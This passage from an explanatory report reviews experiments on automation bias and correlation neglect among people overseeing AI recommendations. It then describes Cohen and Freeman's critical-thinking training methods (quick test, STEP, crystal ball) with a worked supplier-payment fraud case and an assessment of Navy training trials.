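Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions than the others, presumably to save work, but they also rejected fewer right ones. They were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people less willing to reject any suggestion, without making them worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

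An organisation that makes overseers justify every rejection in writing, but not every approval, should expect the same shift toward approval. Overall accuracy may even improve if the AI is usually right, but overseers will let through more of the wrong recommendations, which they are mainly there to catch.

Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 seconds versus 55), which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that a faulty intuition feels the same as a sound one.

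Evidence on time pressure with current AI is limited. Everyone in the aircraft experiment had only seconds to decide, so that experiment cannot show how much time pressure mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, with or without time pressure. The better evidence comes from older automation, where Mosier found that hurried pilots searched less thoroughly.

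Financial incentives did not help in every experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one and gave them nothing for declining to answer. In the two experiments where participants were reminded of these terms at every question, people with AI declined more often. Their rate rose from 2% to 8% in one experiment and from 1% to 7% in the other. The share of questions they answered correctly also rose, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. Both rates were still far below those of people on the same terms without AI, who declined about 40% of the questions and answered 27% correctly.

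In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. A penalty for every mistake may be more effective than a prize most people don't expect to win. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite research on older automation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy.

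### Stated confidence and past performance

Kahn and colleagues described some of their imaginary advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser, whether it was an AI or a human. The description made almost no difference in the young public sample, but it mattered across Horowitz and Kahn's full sample of 9,000.

This result shows that cadets paid attention to information about the source, but it does not show that they could tell which recommendations were wrong. Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign that cadets had well-calibrated trust. Tested systems do normally deserve more weight, but the tested adviser in this experiment was no more likely to be right.

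An AI's past performance has a less consistent effect. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the remaining seven. Three examples may be too few to form an opinion. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that finding holds, people could be less likely to catch each remaining mistake as AI improves.

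### Attitude and expertise

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitude to AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues found that attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

It would be premature to recruit sceptics as overseers. The sceptics also rejected more of the right suggestions, and they did better overall partly because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. If only one in fifty were wrong, the same suspicion might well do more harm than good. Also, in the aircraft experiment, people's beliefs about AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

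Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias did not fall steadily as people's knowledge of AI increased. The pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. The cadets knew considerably more about AI than the public sample, but in the aircraft experiment, a person's AI background did not predict how often they followed wrong advice.

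Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower error rate. The study can't confirm this because attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and people who are only guessing have little reason to reject advice. But skill at the task is probably not the whole explanation, because practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other differences.

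Professional expertise may keep people from following an AI too readily but lead them to make other mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between that information and the information behind the AI's predictions.

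### Agreement with one's first view

Overlap between the AI's evidence and the overseer's matters because people tend to treat an AI's agreement as a second opinion. Suppose a claims handler finds a type of invoice that is four times as likely to appear in a fraudulent claim as in an honest one. If fraud and honesty seemed equally likely before, she should now be 80% sure of fraud, which is odds of 4 to 1. The AI then recommends refusing the claim based on the same invoice. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure, even though the recommendation has given her no new information.

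Counting the invoice twice can also change her decision. Suppose she also has a neighbour's photograph, which is six times as likely to accompany an honest claim as a fraudulent one. Together, the invoice and the photograph put the odds at 6 to 4 in favour of honesty, so she should pay. If she counts the AI's view of the invoice as new evidence, she puts the odds at 16 to 6 in favour of fraud and refuses, which is a worse decision than she would have made without the AI.

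Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of it. The same six researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Northwestern University, then developed the model further and tested it on data. In the later paper, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a person who adds up the evidence on each side and gives the AI's share a weight β. A weight of 1 means no discount for distrust. If she ignores overlap completely, a weak AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone when

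λ > 1 − β/2

where λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. At full weight, the danger begins when she already has more than half of the AI's evidence. At a weight of 0.285, it begins at about 86%.

Kong and colleagues estimated the figure of 0.285 for real people by analysing an existing experiment. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model, both now old. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what the workers knew. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect, in which workers ignore the overlap entirely. Correlation neglect therefore probably did little harm in this experiment.

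The risk may be greater at work, where an overseer and an AI often read the same case file, as radiologists and their software examine the same scan, so much more of their evidence may overlap. The trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' study may have made a similar mistake, as they often stuck with a wrong answer once a single AI agreed with it.

### Rejecting good advice

The workers in Kong and colleagues' data mostly erred by using the AI too little. Help from the AI raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, they ended up with its answer about 70% of the time. A simple rule based on each worker's stated confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question would have followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%.

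With the weaker Llama model, however, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers, who seem to have had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the two numbers.

One likely reason people resisted good advice here but followed bad advice about films is that the workers recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. Participants in the aircraft experiment did the same. The film participants could see the AI's answer before giving any answer, and many had none of their own to defend. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

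Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both showed "algorithm aversion", meaning they rejected correct AI advice, about 45% of the time. That figure seems to include every easier case in which the AI was right and the person kept their first answer, even if that answer was already correct, so it doesn't measure how often people rejected good advice that contradicted them.

In a clearer example from Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion about the company BlackBerry. The suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. The same participants missed most of the errors that depended on the rules, so when they didn't understand the material, they both rejected correct suggestions and accepted wrong ones. Telling them to be more sceptical, or more trusting,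 would have reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system, an older form of automation, had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

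### When person and AI together do better

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the combination fell short in decision-making tasks but showed more promise in creative ones.

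The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI improved people's results where they were better than it alone, but adding people worsened the AI's results where it was better. A natural explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell which suggestions to take, while people who are worse at it than the AI overrule too many of its right answers. Kong and colleagues' data fit this pattern. GPT-4o scored 88.4% alone, compared with 85.1% for workers who used it, while Llama alone did about as well as workers who used it.

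Comparing those workers with GPT-4o sets a high bar. They were less accurate than the model, but far more accurate with its help than without it. An organisation that must have a human decision-maker, for legal or other reasons, may care more about that improvement than about the shortfall.

Where the law allows a choice, some economists favour dividing cases between people and AI. In the radiology study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that each case should generally go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the AI could be corrected. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) similarly found that in fact-checking, once the AI handled some cases by itself, showing its predictions to the people who handled the rest added almost nothing. But dividing cases this way requires knowing which ones the AI can handle,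 and there is no record of how it performs on unfamiliar cases.

### How unfamiliar the cases were

Few of these experiments used truly unfamiliar cases. The film questions come closest, since many participants had no way of knowing the answer and the model had little information to draw on. But these questions tested memory for isolated facts, and participants had to answer without the documents or other evidence that an overseer would normally reason from.

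In the aircraft experiment, the easier cases matched a pattern that people had learned minutes before. The harder cases, in which a feature was completely hidden, were more like unfamiliar ones, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of the error count because nobody could check the advice. The questions in Kong and colleagues' data came from a standard test of academic knowledge. The emissions tables were probably new to most participants, who had only a short tutorial, but the study used no real AI, so the tables could not also be new to the system.

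The 18% from the aircraft experiment is probably too low for unfamiliar cases, because people there could check the advice against a guide. The film results may be too high, because the AI was almost never right. The most relevant number may be the 69% of rule-based errors that people missed when checking emissions figures. They had all the evidence they needed on the screen but didn't understand it well enough to see that the suggestion was wrong.

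## How to build and test an argument about a recommendation

An overseer can have all the evidence and still not know whether it supports the recommendation. In the 1990s, Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and their colleagues at Cognitive Technologies, a company in Virginia, developed a method for judging this and taught it to American military officers. The officers learned to build an argument and then search it for faults. An argument here is a link from evidence to a conclusion, together with the assumptions the link depends on.

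The research studied officers making their own judgments from radar, radio and intelligence reports, without an AI adviser. The researchers drew the method from interviews in which officers recalled difficult decisions, and they modelled much of it on what the more experienced officers did differently. This is a sensible way to find a method, but it doesn't prove that the method works. Experienced people can share a bad habit, and people who describe a decision afterwards may make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

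### From recognition to argument

*Metarecognition in time-stressed decision making* (Cohen and Freeman, 1996) describes the recognition/metacognition model, in which recognition comes first, as it did for Klein's fire commanders. For example, an officer sees a fast, low aircraft heading for the ship from an unfriendly country and recognises an attack. The officer keeps this first impression but then uses metacognition, the monitoring and correcting of one's own thinking, to check it and, if necessary, repair it.

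To check it, she separates what she observed from what she inferred. The aircraft's speed and course are observations, while its intention to attack is an inference. Then she looks for faults in the argument that connects them, a step the researchers call critiquing. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, distinguish three kinds of fault:

- *Incompleteness*: the evidence doesn't bear on the conclusion that matters. An aircraft's movements may show that it is military but not whether it is hostile.
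- *Conflict*: some evidence supports the conclusion and some opposes it. The aircraft is heading for the ship, which suggests an attack, but it is flying slowly, which suggests a routine patrol.
- *Unreliable assumptions*: the argument depends on something the officer hasn't examined. A turn towards the ship suggests an attack only if the aircraft is close enough to have detected the ship.

If the aircraft turns out to be too far away, the officer has one fewer reason to expect an attack, but the distance isn't a reason to rule one out.

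She can correct a fault by collecting more data, searching her memory for something she has overlooked, or changing an assumption and seeing what follows.

Correcting one fault in an argument often creates another. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, describe an army planner who expects the enemy to attack in the south, where it has had the most success and has the best roads and supplies. He notices that his argument is incomplete, because he has seen none of the usual preparations and hasn't compared the enemy's forces in the two sectors. When he compares them, he finds that the northern troops are stronger, better led and better at crossing rivers. This conflicts with his prediction, so he supposes that the northern force will make only a diversionary attack, a new assumption that may be false.

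The planner has still made progress, because he now has a specific question to investigate, which is whether the northern attack is a diversion. According to Cohen and colleagues, proficient officers tended to fill gaps and explain conflicts first, using assumptions if they had to, and only then ask whether the assumptions were believable. All their doubts about a conclusion then became doubts about assumptions, which made them easier to compare.

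The method depends on the overseer knowing the field. A planner who knew nothing about river crossings would not have thought to compare the two forces' skill at them. The method should therefore help most when a case fits no known pattern but belongs to a field the overseer knows well. It would have done little for the people who had to answer questions about films they couldn't remember.

### The quick test

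Officers under threat may not have time for any of this. They use the quick test to decide whether to think further or act. Freeman and Cohen, in *Training Metacognitive Skills for Situation Assessment*, put it as three questions:

1. Is there time before I have to commit to a decision?
2. Would a mistake be costly?
3. Is the situation unfamiliar, or is there a specific problem with my view of it?

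The officer thinks further only if all three answers are yes. Otherwise she acts on her current judgement. She also stops deliberating once the risk of further delay outweighs the likely benefit.

In the naval interviews, experienced officers answered these questions more carefully. Less experienced officers considered their time up once the ship was within the published range of the enemy's weapons. Experienced officers asked at what range this enemy had fired in the past, how good the visibility was, and what the pilot would have to do before firing, such as changing altitude, and they often found that they had more time than the published range suggested. They also gave more thought to long-term consequences, such as an international incident, and were quicker to notice when an aircraft only partly matched the pattern of an attack.

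An overseer can get the third question wrong when an unfamiliar case resembles a familiar one. She may answer no and approve a case that needed a second look. An organisation can reduce this risk by choosing some triggers in advance, such as a payment above a certain sum, so that the answer doesn't depend only on how the case feels to her.

An overseer who runs out of time has to act on her best current judgement. She doesn't have to accept the AI's recommendation, and her judgement may be to refuse it or to choose whatever is easiest to undo.

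### STEP and the circling aircraft

Cohen and colleagues teach the longer process as a cycle called STEP (story, test, evaluate, plan). They illustrate it with an incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on a US warship's radar at close range, heading for the ship at the speed of a military plane. It did not answer radio warnings, and after two miles it began to circle. The ship's tactical action officer suspected it was hostile.

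He began with a story, an account of what must have happened, what should be happening now and what will happen next if the conclusion is true. In his story, a Libyan pilot had taken off, flown low and turned straight towards the ship to attack before the crew was ready. Libya had a motive because its leader claimed the gulf as territorial waters.

When he tested this story against what he had seen, two facts didn't fit. An attacker had no obvious reason to stop and circle, and this aircraft was giving off no electronic signals. The officer kept the story and looked for an explanation. He found that both facts would fit if the pilot had come to target the ship but his radar had broken.

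The captain then evaluated this story. It was hard to believe that an attacker whose radar had failed would circle in plain view, so the captain tried a different story. Perhaps the aircraft was American, its radio was off or broken, and the pilot was flying the triangular pattern that returning aircraft used to identify themselves. The track didn't look much like a triangle, and to explain that, the captain supposed that the pilot was flying the pattern very badly.

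Both stories included broken equipment, and the captain's also required a clumsy pilot. He preferred his own because a badly flown triangle was easier to believe than an attacker circling with a broken radar, not because he had counted the assumptions in each story.

The captain still planned for the possibility that he was wrong. The crew kept watching the aircraft and readied the relevant weapons. He turned out to be right, but the plan mattered because it let him wait without leaving the ship defenceless if he was wrong.

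Building a good story takes skill. Less experienced officers often considered only an aircraft's speed, altitude, range and heading. The training gives them a template for a hostile story, in which they also have to explain why this country would attack, why it would choose this ship and send this aircraft, how the pilot found the ship, and how he will get into position to fire. If an enemy seems to have sent a light aircraft against a powerful cruiser, the officer has to explain that choice or doubt the story.

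### The crystal ball technique

An officer who feels sure of her conclusion has little reason to search for hidden assumptions. The crystal ball technique makes her do it:

1. Choose an important conclusion, however sure of it you are.
2. Imagine that an infallible crystal ball reveals that the conclusion is wrong, even though the evidence is just as you observed it.
3. Explain how that could be.
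4. Imagine that the crystal ball rules out this explanation too, and go back to step 3. Stop when your explanations seem to represent the main ways the conclusion could be wrong.

With the crystal ball, a confident person has to start by supposing that she is wrong, so she can't simply say no, as she could if a colleague asked whether she might be wrong.

One officer in a training class was certain that the enemy would cross a river at a particular point, which was close, shallow and well concealed. The class found nine ways he could be wrong. For example, the enemy might see the defenders moving there and go elsewhere, might have equipment good enough to cross at other points, might use aircraft, or might not need to cross at all. The officer's prediction depended on none of these being true.

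He had to deal with each of these possibilities, though none of them refuted the prediction. Freeman and Cohen write that an officer can dismiss a possibility as implausible, investigate it, change the plan to make it less likely, prepare a contingency plan, or accept it as a known risk. They report that the exercise usually takes less than five minutes.

The technique also works in reverse. The crystal ball shows that a conclusion is right despite the evidence against it, and the officer has to explain that evidence. In another naval incident, an aircraft approached a US cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and ignoring electronic requests to identify itself. This suggested an attack, but the aircraft was flying slowly. The officer responsible for air defence made himself assume that it was hostile and tried to explain the speed.

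The pilot might have been looking for the ship by eye, but then he would have flown a search pattern, not a straight course. He might have known the ship's position in advance, but he wasn't flying directly towards it. He might have been searching electronically, but his radar was silent. The only explanation left was that he meant to fire blind, which the officer thought unlikely. The officer held his fire and used the ship's fire control radar to warn the pilot, who immediately identified his aircraft as friendly.

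An overseer needs this technique for recommendations she wants to reject as well as those she wants to accept. Explaining how a recommendation could be wrong can guard against overreliance, and explaining how it could be right can guard against underreliance. Most participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected a correct suggestion about BlackBerry's emissions. If they had been required to assume it was correct, some might have looked for a second way of accounting for electricity, though the exercise couldn't have given them knowledge they lacked.

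### How many excuses are too many

An officer should not reject a conclusion because of one conflicting fact. In a complicated situation, every possible story may conflict with some of the evidence, including the true one, so an officer who drops each story at the first conflict will end up with none. The conflicting fact may also be wrong, or may not mean what it usually means.

But a person could defend any conclusion by explaining away every fact that conflicts with it, so the method needs a limit. Freeman and Cohen teach officers to notice each unexpected event, explain it in a way that fits their current conclusion, and then judge whether all their explanations so far are plausible together. If they aren't, the officers change the conclusion.

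In their example, an officer expects the enemy's main attack in the south and only a diversion in the north. Then someone destroys a major bridge in front of the enemy's southern force, the enemy's radios go silent on both fronts, and enemy reinforcements arrive in the north. He can explain each event separately. Perhaps his own side destroyed the bridge, the enemy is using radio silence to hide where it will attack, and the reinforcements are inexperienced troops meant for the diversion. But he may find it hard to believe that all three explanations are true.

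He can make the story more likely to be true by finding a common cause. His own side's air and artillery strikes, for example, might have destroyed both the bridge and the enemy's radio facilities. If three independent explanations each have a 50% chance of being true, there is a 12.5% chance that all of them are. If one explanation covers two of the events, only two explanations need to be true, and the chance rises to 25%.

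If someone who expects the main attack in the south has already explained away evidence against it, he may struggle to explain why two enemy regiments then move from south to north. Freeman and Cohen tell him to set his explanations aside and ask what these events would usually mean, which is a main attack in the north. He then has to explain the facts that pointed south, such as the good roads and the earlier successes. There is no fixed limit on how many explanations a conclusion can need. It becomes doubtful when the rival conclusion needs fewer explanations or has more believable ones.

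Officers also have to watch for excuses that could explain away any surprise. Cohen and colleagues warn that assuming the enemy has a master plan of deception can explain every surprise without being convincing. For an overseer, the equivalent is assuming "the AI must know something I don't". This may be true in a particular case, but it would excuse any recommendation, so she should accept it only if she can find out what the AI knows.

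### A worked case: the supplier's new bank account

This invented case shows how an overseer might use the whole method. An accounts clerk reviews payments proposed by an AI system. The system recommends releasing £48,000 to a packaging supplier whose bank details changed six days ago. In an email, the supplier explained that a foreign group had bought the company and that customers should now pay into the group's account abroad. The case is unfamiliar to both the clerk and the AI, because the clerk has handled many changes of bank details but never one that followed a takeover, and almost all the payments in the AI's record went to domestic accounts.

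She starts with the quick test. The payment is due today, but the contract allows ten days' grace, so she has time. A mistake would be costly, because she might never recover money sent to a thief. The case is also far from routine, so she decides to think further.

The AI gives three reasons to release the payment, and the clerk sees two reasons to hold it. She writes down the gaps or assumptions in each argument.

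| Evidence | Supports | Gap or hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice matches the order and the delivery note | Release | Shows that the company owes the money, but not whose account this is |
| The request came from the supplier's usual email address | Release | Nobody else has access to the mailbox |
| A newspaper reported the takeover | Release | A thief did not use the news as a pretext |
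| The email gives a new phone number for questions | Hold | The group has not moved the supplier's finance staff |
| The request came just before the year's largest invoice | Hold | The date of the takeover does not explain the timing |

The question is who owns the account, and the matching invoice has no bearing on that, even though it looks like the best reason to pay. The clerk also shouldn't count the AI's recommendation as further evidence, because the AI based it on documents she has already read.

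She then builds two stories. If the request is genuine, the supplier's staff know about the new account and expect the money there. If it is a fraud, a thief got into the supplier's mailbox, read about the order and the takeover, and waited for a large invoice. The staff know nothing about the new account, and in a few weeks they will ask why nobody has paid them.

Next, she imagines that a crystal ball shows the account is not the supplier's, even though the invoice, the email address and the takeover are all real. Her first explanation is that a thief has access to the mailbox. When the crystal ball rules that out, she thinks of a dishonest employee at the supplier, then someone in her own office who altered the account number, and then a typing error. She also supposes the opposite, that the account is genuine despite the new phone number and the timing. In that case, the group might have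 moved the finance team to its head office and taken over billing at the end of the quarter.

She now needs a check that would come out differently in the two stories. Replying to the email or calling the new phone number is useless, because a thief could be answering both and would confirm the change. She calls the number in the original contract, asks for the finance manager she has dealt with before, and has him read out the new account number. He should be able to do this if the request is genuine, but he won't know the number if a thief sent the email. She doesn't read it out for him to confirm, because a busy person might agree without checking.

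The call would also reveal a typing error or a change made in her own office, since the two numbers would differ. But it wouldn't expose a dishonest finance manager, so for a sum this large she also asks one of the supplier's directors to confirm the account.

Her fallback plan covers both possible mistakes. If she can't reach anyone, she holds the payment for up to ten days and leaves a message on the old number explaining why. If the supplier confirms the account and she releases the money, she arranges to hear the next day whether it has arrived, and calls the bank immediately if it hasn't.

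Suppose the finance manager has never heard of the new account. Another email then says the group hasn't told local staff yet. The account turns out to be in a private individual's name, and a further email says this is temporary. Each explanation could be true, but the request is now genuine only if several unlikely explanations are all true, while fraud alone would explain everything, so the clerk should reject the recommendation.

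A company could get much of this protection from a rule that staff must call a known number whenever bank details change. When people already understand a danger, such a rule is quicker and more reliable than asking each clerk to reason it out. The method is more useful for dangers that nobody has written a rule for yet.

### Adapting the method to decision aids

The officers were trained to judge the situation, but the clerk had to judge the AI system as well as the supplier. In 1997, Cohen worked with Raja Parasuraman, whose research on complacency came up earlier, and two others to adapt the method for people using decision aids. They did this for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army programme to develop an intelligent assistant for a future attack and scout helicopter. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes the part that managed the cockpit displays.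 This older automation estimated what the crew intended to do, selected the pages and symbols to show, and helped to allocate tasks.

According to Cohen and colleagues, the training taught people to monitor how reliable the aid's conclusions were and to vary how they worked with the aid according to their trust in it, the stakes and the time available. This resembles the quick test, except that it uses trust in the aid instead of familiarity with the situation. A pilot would accept the aid's conclusion if he had only seconds to decide and good reason to trust the aid, but would examine the conclusion first if he had more time, the stakes were high and he had less reason for trust.

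This kind of trust has to vary from case to case. St. John, Manes and Osga argue in *A "Trust But Verify" Design for Course of Action Displays* that users should base their trust on known features of the situation that affect the aid's reliability. In the payment case, the foreign account is one such feature. The clerk can treat the AI's recommendation as a conclusion that depends on the assumption that the AI handles this kind of case well, which she has good reason to doubt here.

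Users of a current language model will often find that assumption harder to check, but they can ask the model questions. This fits a later theory of Cohen's, which treats critical thinking as a dialogue of questions about alternative possibilities. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battle Command* (Riedel, Morath and McGonigle, 2001) summarises the theory. The model may suggest a possibility that the overseer has missed, but its answers can't independently confirm its own recommendation, for the same reason that the clerk can't verify the email by replying to it.

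### Three similar techniques

The technique most similar to the crystal ball is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. Cohen and colleagues also use the crystal ball this way, by supposing that people carry out a plan but don't achieve its goal. The main difference is that in the basic crystal ball exercise, people have to explain evidence that seemed to support a false conclusion, rather than the failure of a plan. A premortem on the £48,000 payment might reveal problems unrelated to who owns the account, such as paying the same invoice twice, but it might not make the clerk ask how an email from the right address could be false.

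Psychologists also use a lighter exercise called "consider the opposite", in which a person lists reasons why her judgement might be wrong, or asks whether she would have found the same evidence convincing if it had pointed the other way. This takes little training and suits a quick review. But she can stop after one weak reason, whereas in the crystal ball exercise her first explanation is rejected and she has to find another. She also doesn't have to fit her reasons into a complete story, so she may not notice if they contradict each other.

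Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses for slower work. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She takes one item of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. She gives most attention to evidence that counts against a hypothesis, and tentatively prefers the hypothesis with the least against it. The table also makes it obvious when evidence doesn't help her choose between hypotheses, as with the matching invoice, which is consistent with both an honest request and a fraud.

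The table, though, can hide the assumptions that the story method brings out if it is used mechanically. In the Gulf of Sidra, the circling and the lack of signals counted against the aircraft being hostile, while the silent radio and the poor triangle counted against its being friendly. The captain could choose between the two hypotheses only by asking what he would have to assume to explain each pair of facts. The table works better when there are many hypotheses, because someone working on one story at a time may become attached to the first. An overseer could combine the two methods by listing the hypotheses in a table and then using the crystal ball on the evidence that seems to rule out each one.

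### The Bayesian objection

Story-building resembles confirmation bias, in which a person gives a fact less weight because it conflicts with her current belief. The reverse crystal ball seems to train people to do this. In the simple version of Bayesian updating, by contrast, a person multiplies the odds on a conclusion by a fixed number for each independent piece of evidence, as the claims handler did with the invoice and the photograph. Each piece therefore counts for the same amount whatever she already believes.

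Cohen and colleagues give three replies. They first argue that people learn something by trying to explain a conflicting fact, because they find out what they would have to assume and often see a way to test it. The incident with the slow aircraft supports this. The officer could check his first three explanations for its speed against what he had observed, and none fit. He couldn't test the fourth, that the pilot meant to fire blind, but he thought it unlikely, so he had reason to hold his fire.

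Second, a conflict can reveal that a source is unreliable. If one report contradicts many others, it may be wrong. This is true, and a Bayesian can agree. The fixed numbers come from a simple model in which each source's reliability is already known. A fuller model would include the chance that a source is faulty, so it would also give less weight to a lone report that contradicts the rest. The reply works against simple Bayesian models, but not against reasoning with probabilities in general.

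Their third reply is less convincing. They say that no story fits all the facts, and that nobody can picture or plan for a mixture such as a 55% chance of attack in the north and a 45% chance in the south. But a commander can keep reserves where they could reach either sector. The clerk can also act on odds without picturing anything. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of fraud, releasing the £48,000 has an expected loss of £4,800, so she should wait if a day's delay costs £100.

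But she needed more than the odds to decide whom to call. She found the right check by working out what the supplier's staff would know in each story. A full decision analysis could compare the value of several checks, but someone would have to think of them first. Someone would also have to think of the possible conclusions. Cohen and colleagues object that formal decision theory requires a complete list of hypotheses at the start, and in an unfamiliar case the true explanation may not be on anyone's list. The crystal ball is a way to add to that list.

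Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a simpler one that includes it, although adding a detail can never make a scenario more probable. Each time an overseer patches a story, she adds a detail, and she may find the result more convincing when she should find it less so. Before she accepts an excuse, she can roughly estimate how often it is true in general, for example how often a finance manager really doesn't know his own company's bank account.

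## Whether training in argument improves judgement

Cohen, Freeman and their colleagues tested their method in three trials, two with officers at US Navy schools and one with US Army officers. Dutch researchers later ran more trials. Training led officers to find more evidence and think of more explanations when asked to in a test, most clearly in the Navy trials. Their conclusions also improved on some problems, but these were usually judged against one senior officer's opinion. No participant in any of the trials had advice from an AI system, so the results concern people judging for themselves.

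### Two trials on a simulated warship

In both Navy trials, which Cohen and colleagues report together, each officer sat at a computer that showed the ships and aircraft around a simulated warship. The display labelled almost all of them "unknown". The researchers paused the scenario three times, picked out one aircraft or ship, and asked the officers to:

- say what it intended to do, and defend that view
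- list other possible intentions, with their confidence in each
- argue for an intention they did not believe in
- find evidence against an intention that the researchers named, and then defend that intention anyway
- say what they would do next.

Officers took one scenario before the training and a different one afterwards, and the researchers varied which came first.

The first trial took place at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, with 60 officers who had served for 9.5 years on average. Forty received 90 minutes of training. The other 20 took psychological tests, heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed difficult problems in their jobs. The trial took one day, and officers showed signs of fatigue by the final test.

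The second trial had 35 officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. They attended five two-hour sessions over two weeks. Two of the sessions were for training, and the officers practised on the same simulator that the researchers used for the tests. This trial had no control group.

| Average per pause | Trial 1, untrained | Trial 1, trained | Trial 2, before | Trial 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
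| Items of conflicting evidence found | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Explanations of conflicting evidence | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Alternative assessments of intent | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Agreement with the expert, in the scenario that improved | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

In the first trial, trained officers clearly found more conflicting evidence and were about twice as likely to make a contingency plan for opening fire (13% versus 6%). They also gave more explanations and alternatives, but those differences could easily be due to chance. In the second trial, which had longer and more realistic training, all three measures of reasoning rose reliably, including a 41% increase in the number of alternative assessments.

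A retired naval officer rated the arguments from the second trial without knowing which came from before the training. The average barely changed, from 5.3 to 5.4 out of 10, so the officers do not seem to have been padding their answers. Their arguments also became more varied. The share about how the aircraft or ship had moved fell from 61% to 51%, and officers said more about what the other country wanted, what it could do and whether this ship was a likely target. They also became better at arguing for a view they rejected, giving 4.3 arguments per pause instead of 3.0. An overseer needs that skill when her first reaction to a recommendation is to turn it down.

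The second trial had no control group, though, so its results cannot separate the effect of the method from that of practice. By the final test, the officers had spent four more hours with the simulator, and only 14% of them had ever held the job it simulated.

In a Dutch experiment described in *Supporting Decision Making by a Critical Thinking Tool* (Schraagen, Eikelboom and Te Brake, 2005), 60 people, mostly students, were asked to work out the cause of an imaginary explosion in six successive scenarios. They received no training between scenarios, but their average score rose from 43% on the first two to 68% on the last two, which gives some idea of how much practice can help. That gain of 25 percentage points is larger than that of the Navy officers, who came 21 points closer to their expert. The comparison is rough because students new to a task probably improve faster than officers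 do.

### Better judgement, or fewer suspected attacks?

The most striking figure from the Navy trials is the rise from 43% to 77% in agreement with the expert. In each trial, however, agreement improved in one of the two scenarios and did not change in the other. In the second trial, the improvement was statistically reliable at only one of the three pauses. The first trial had 60 participants, but the researchers varied the order of the scenarios, so its figures come from only about 20 trained and 10 untrained officers, those who took the relevant scenario as their final test.

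In that scenario, an aircraft or ship might have been on a search and rescue mission or using the rescue as cover to get close and attack. Untrained officers were more inclined to call it hostile, while trained officers, like the expert, were more inclined to offer help.

Officers would have produced the same result if they had only become less ready to see an attack, and the training may have encouraged this. Cohen and colleagues explain their method through three real incidents, and in all three the officers held their fire. A trainee could come away believing that suspicious aircraft are usually harmless, which would raise her score whenever the aircraft is harmless and lower it whenever it isn't. In the terms used earlier for the claims handler, her criterion would have changed but not her discrimination. Agreement with the expert did not fall in the other scenario, but that is evidence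 against this explanation only if the scenario contained a real attacker.

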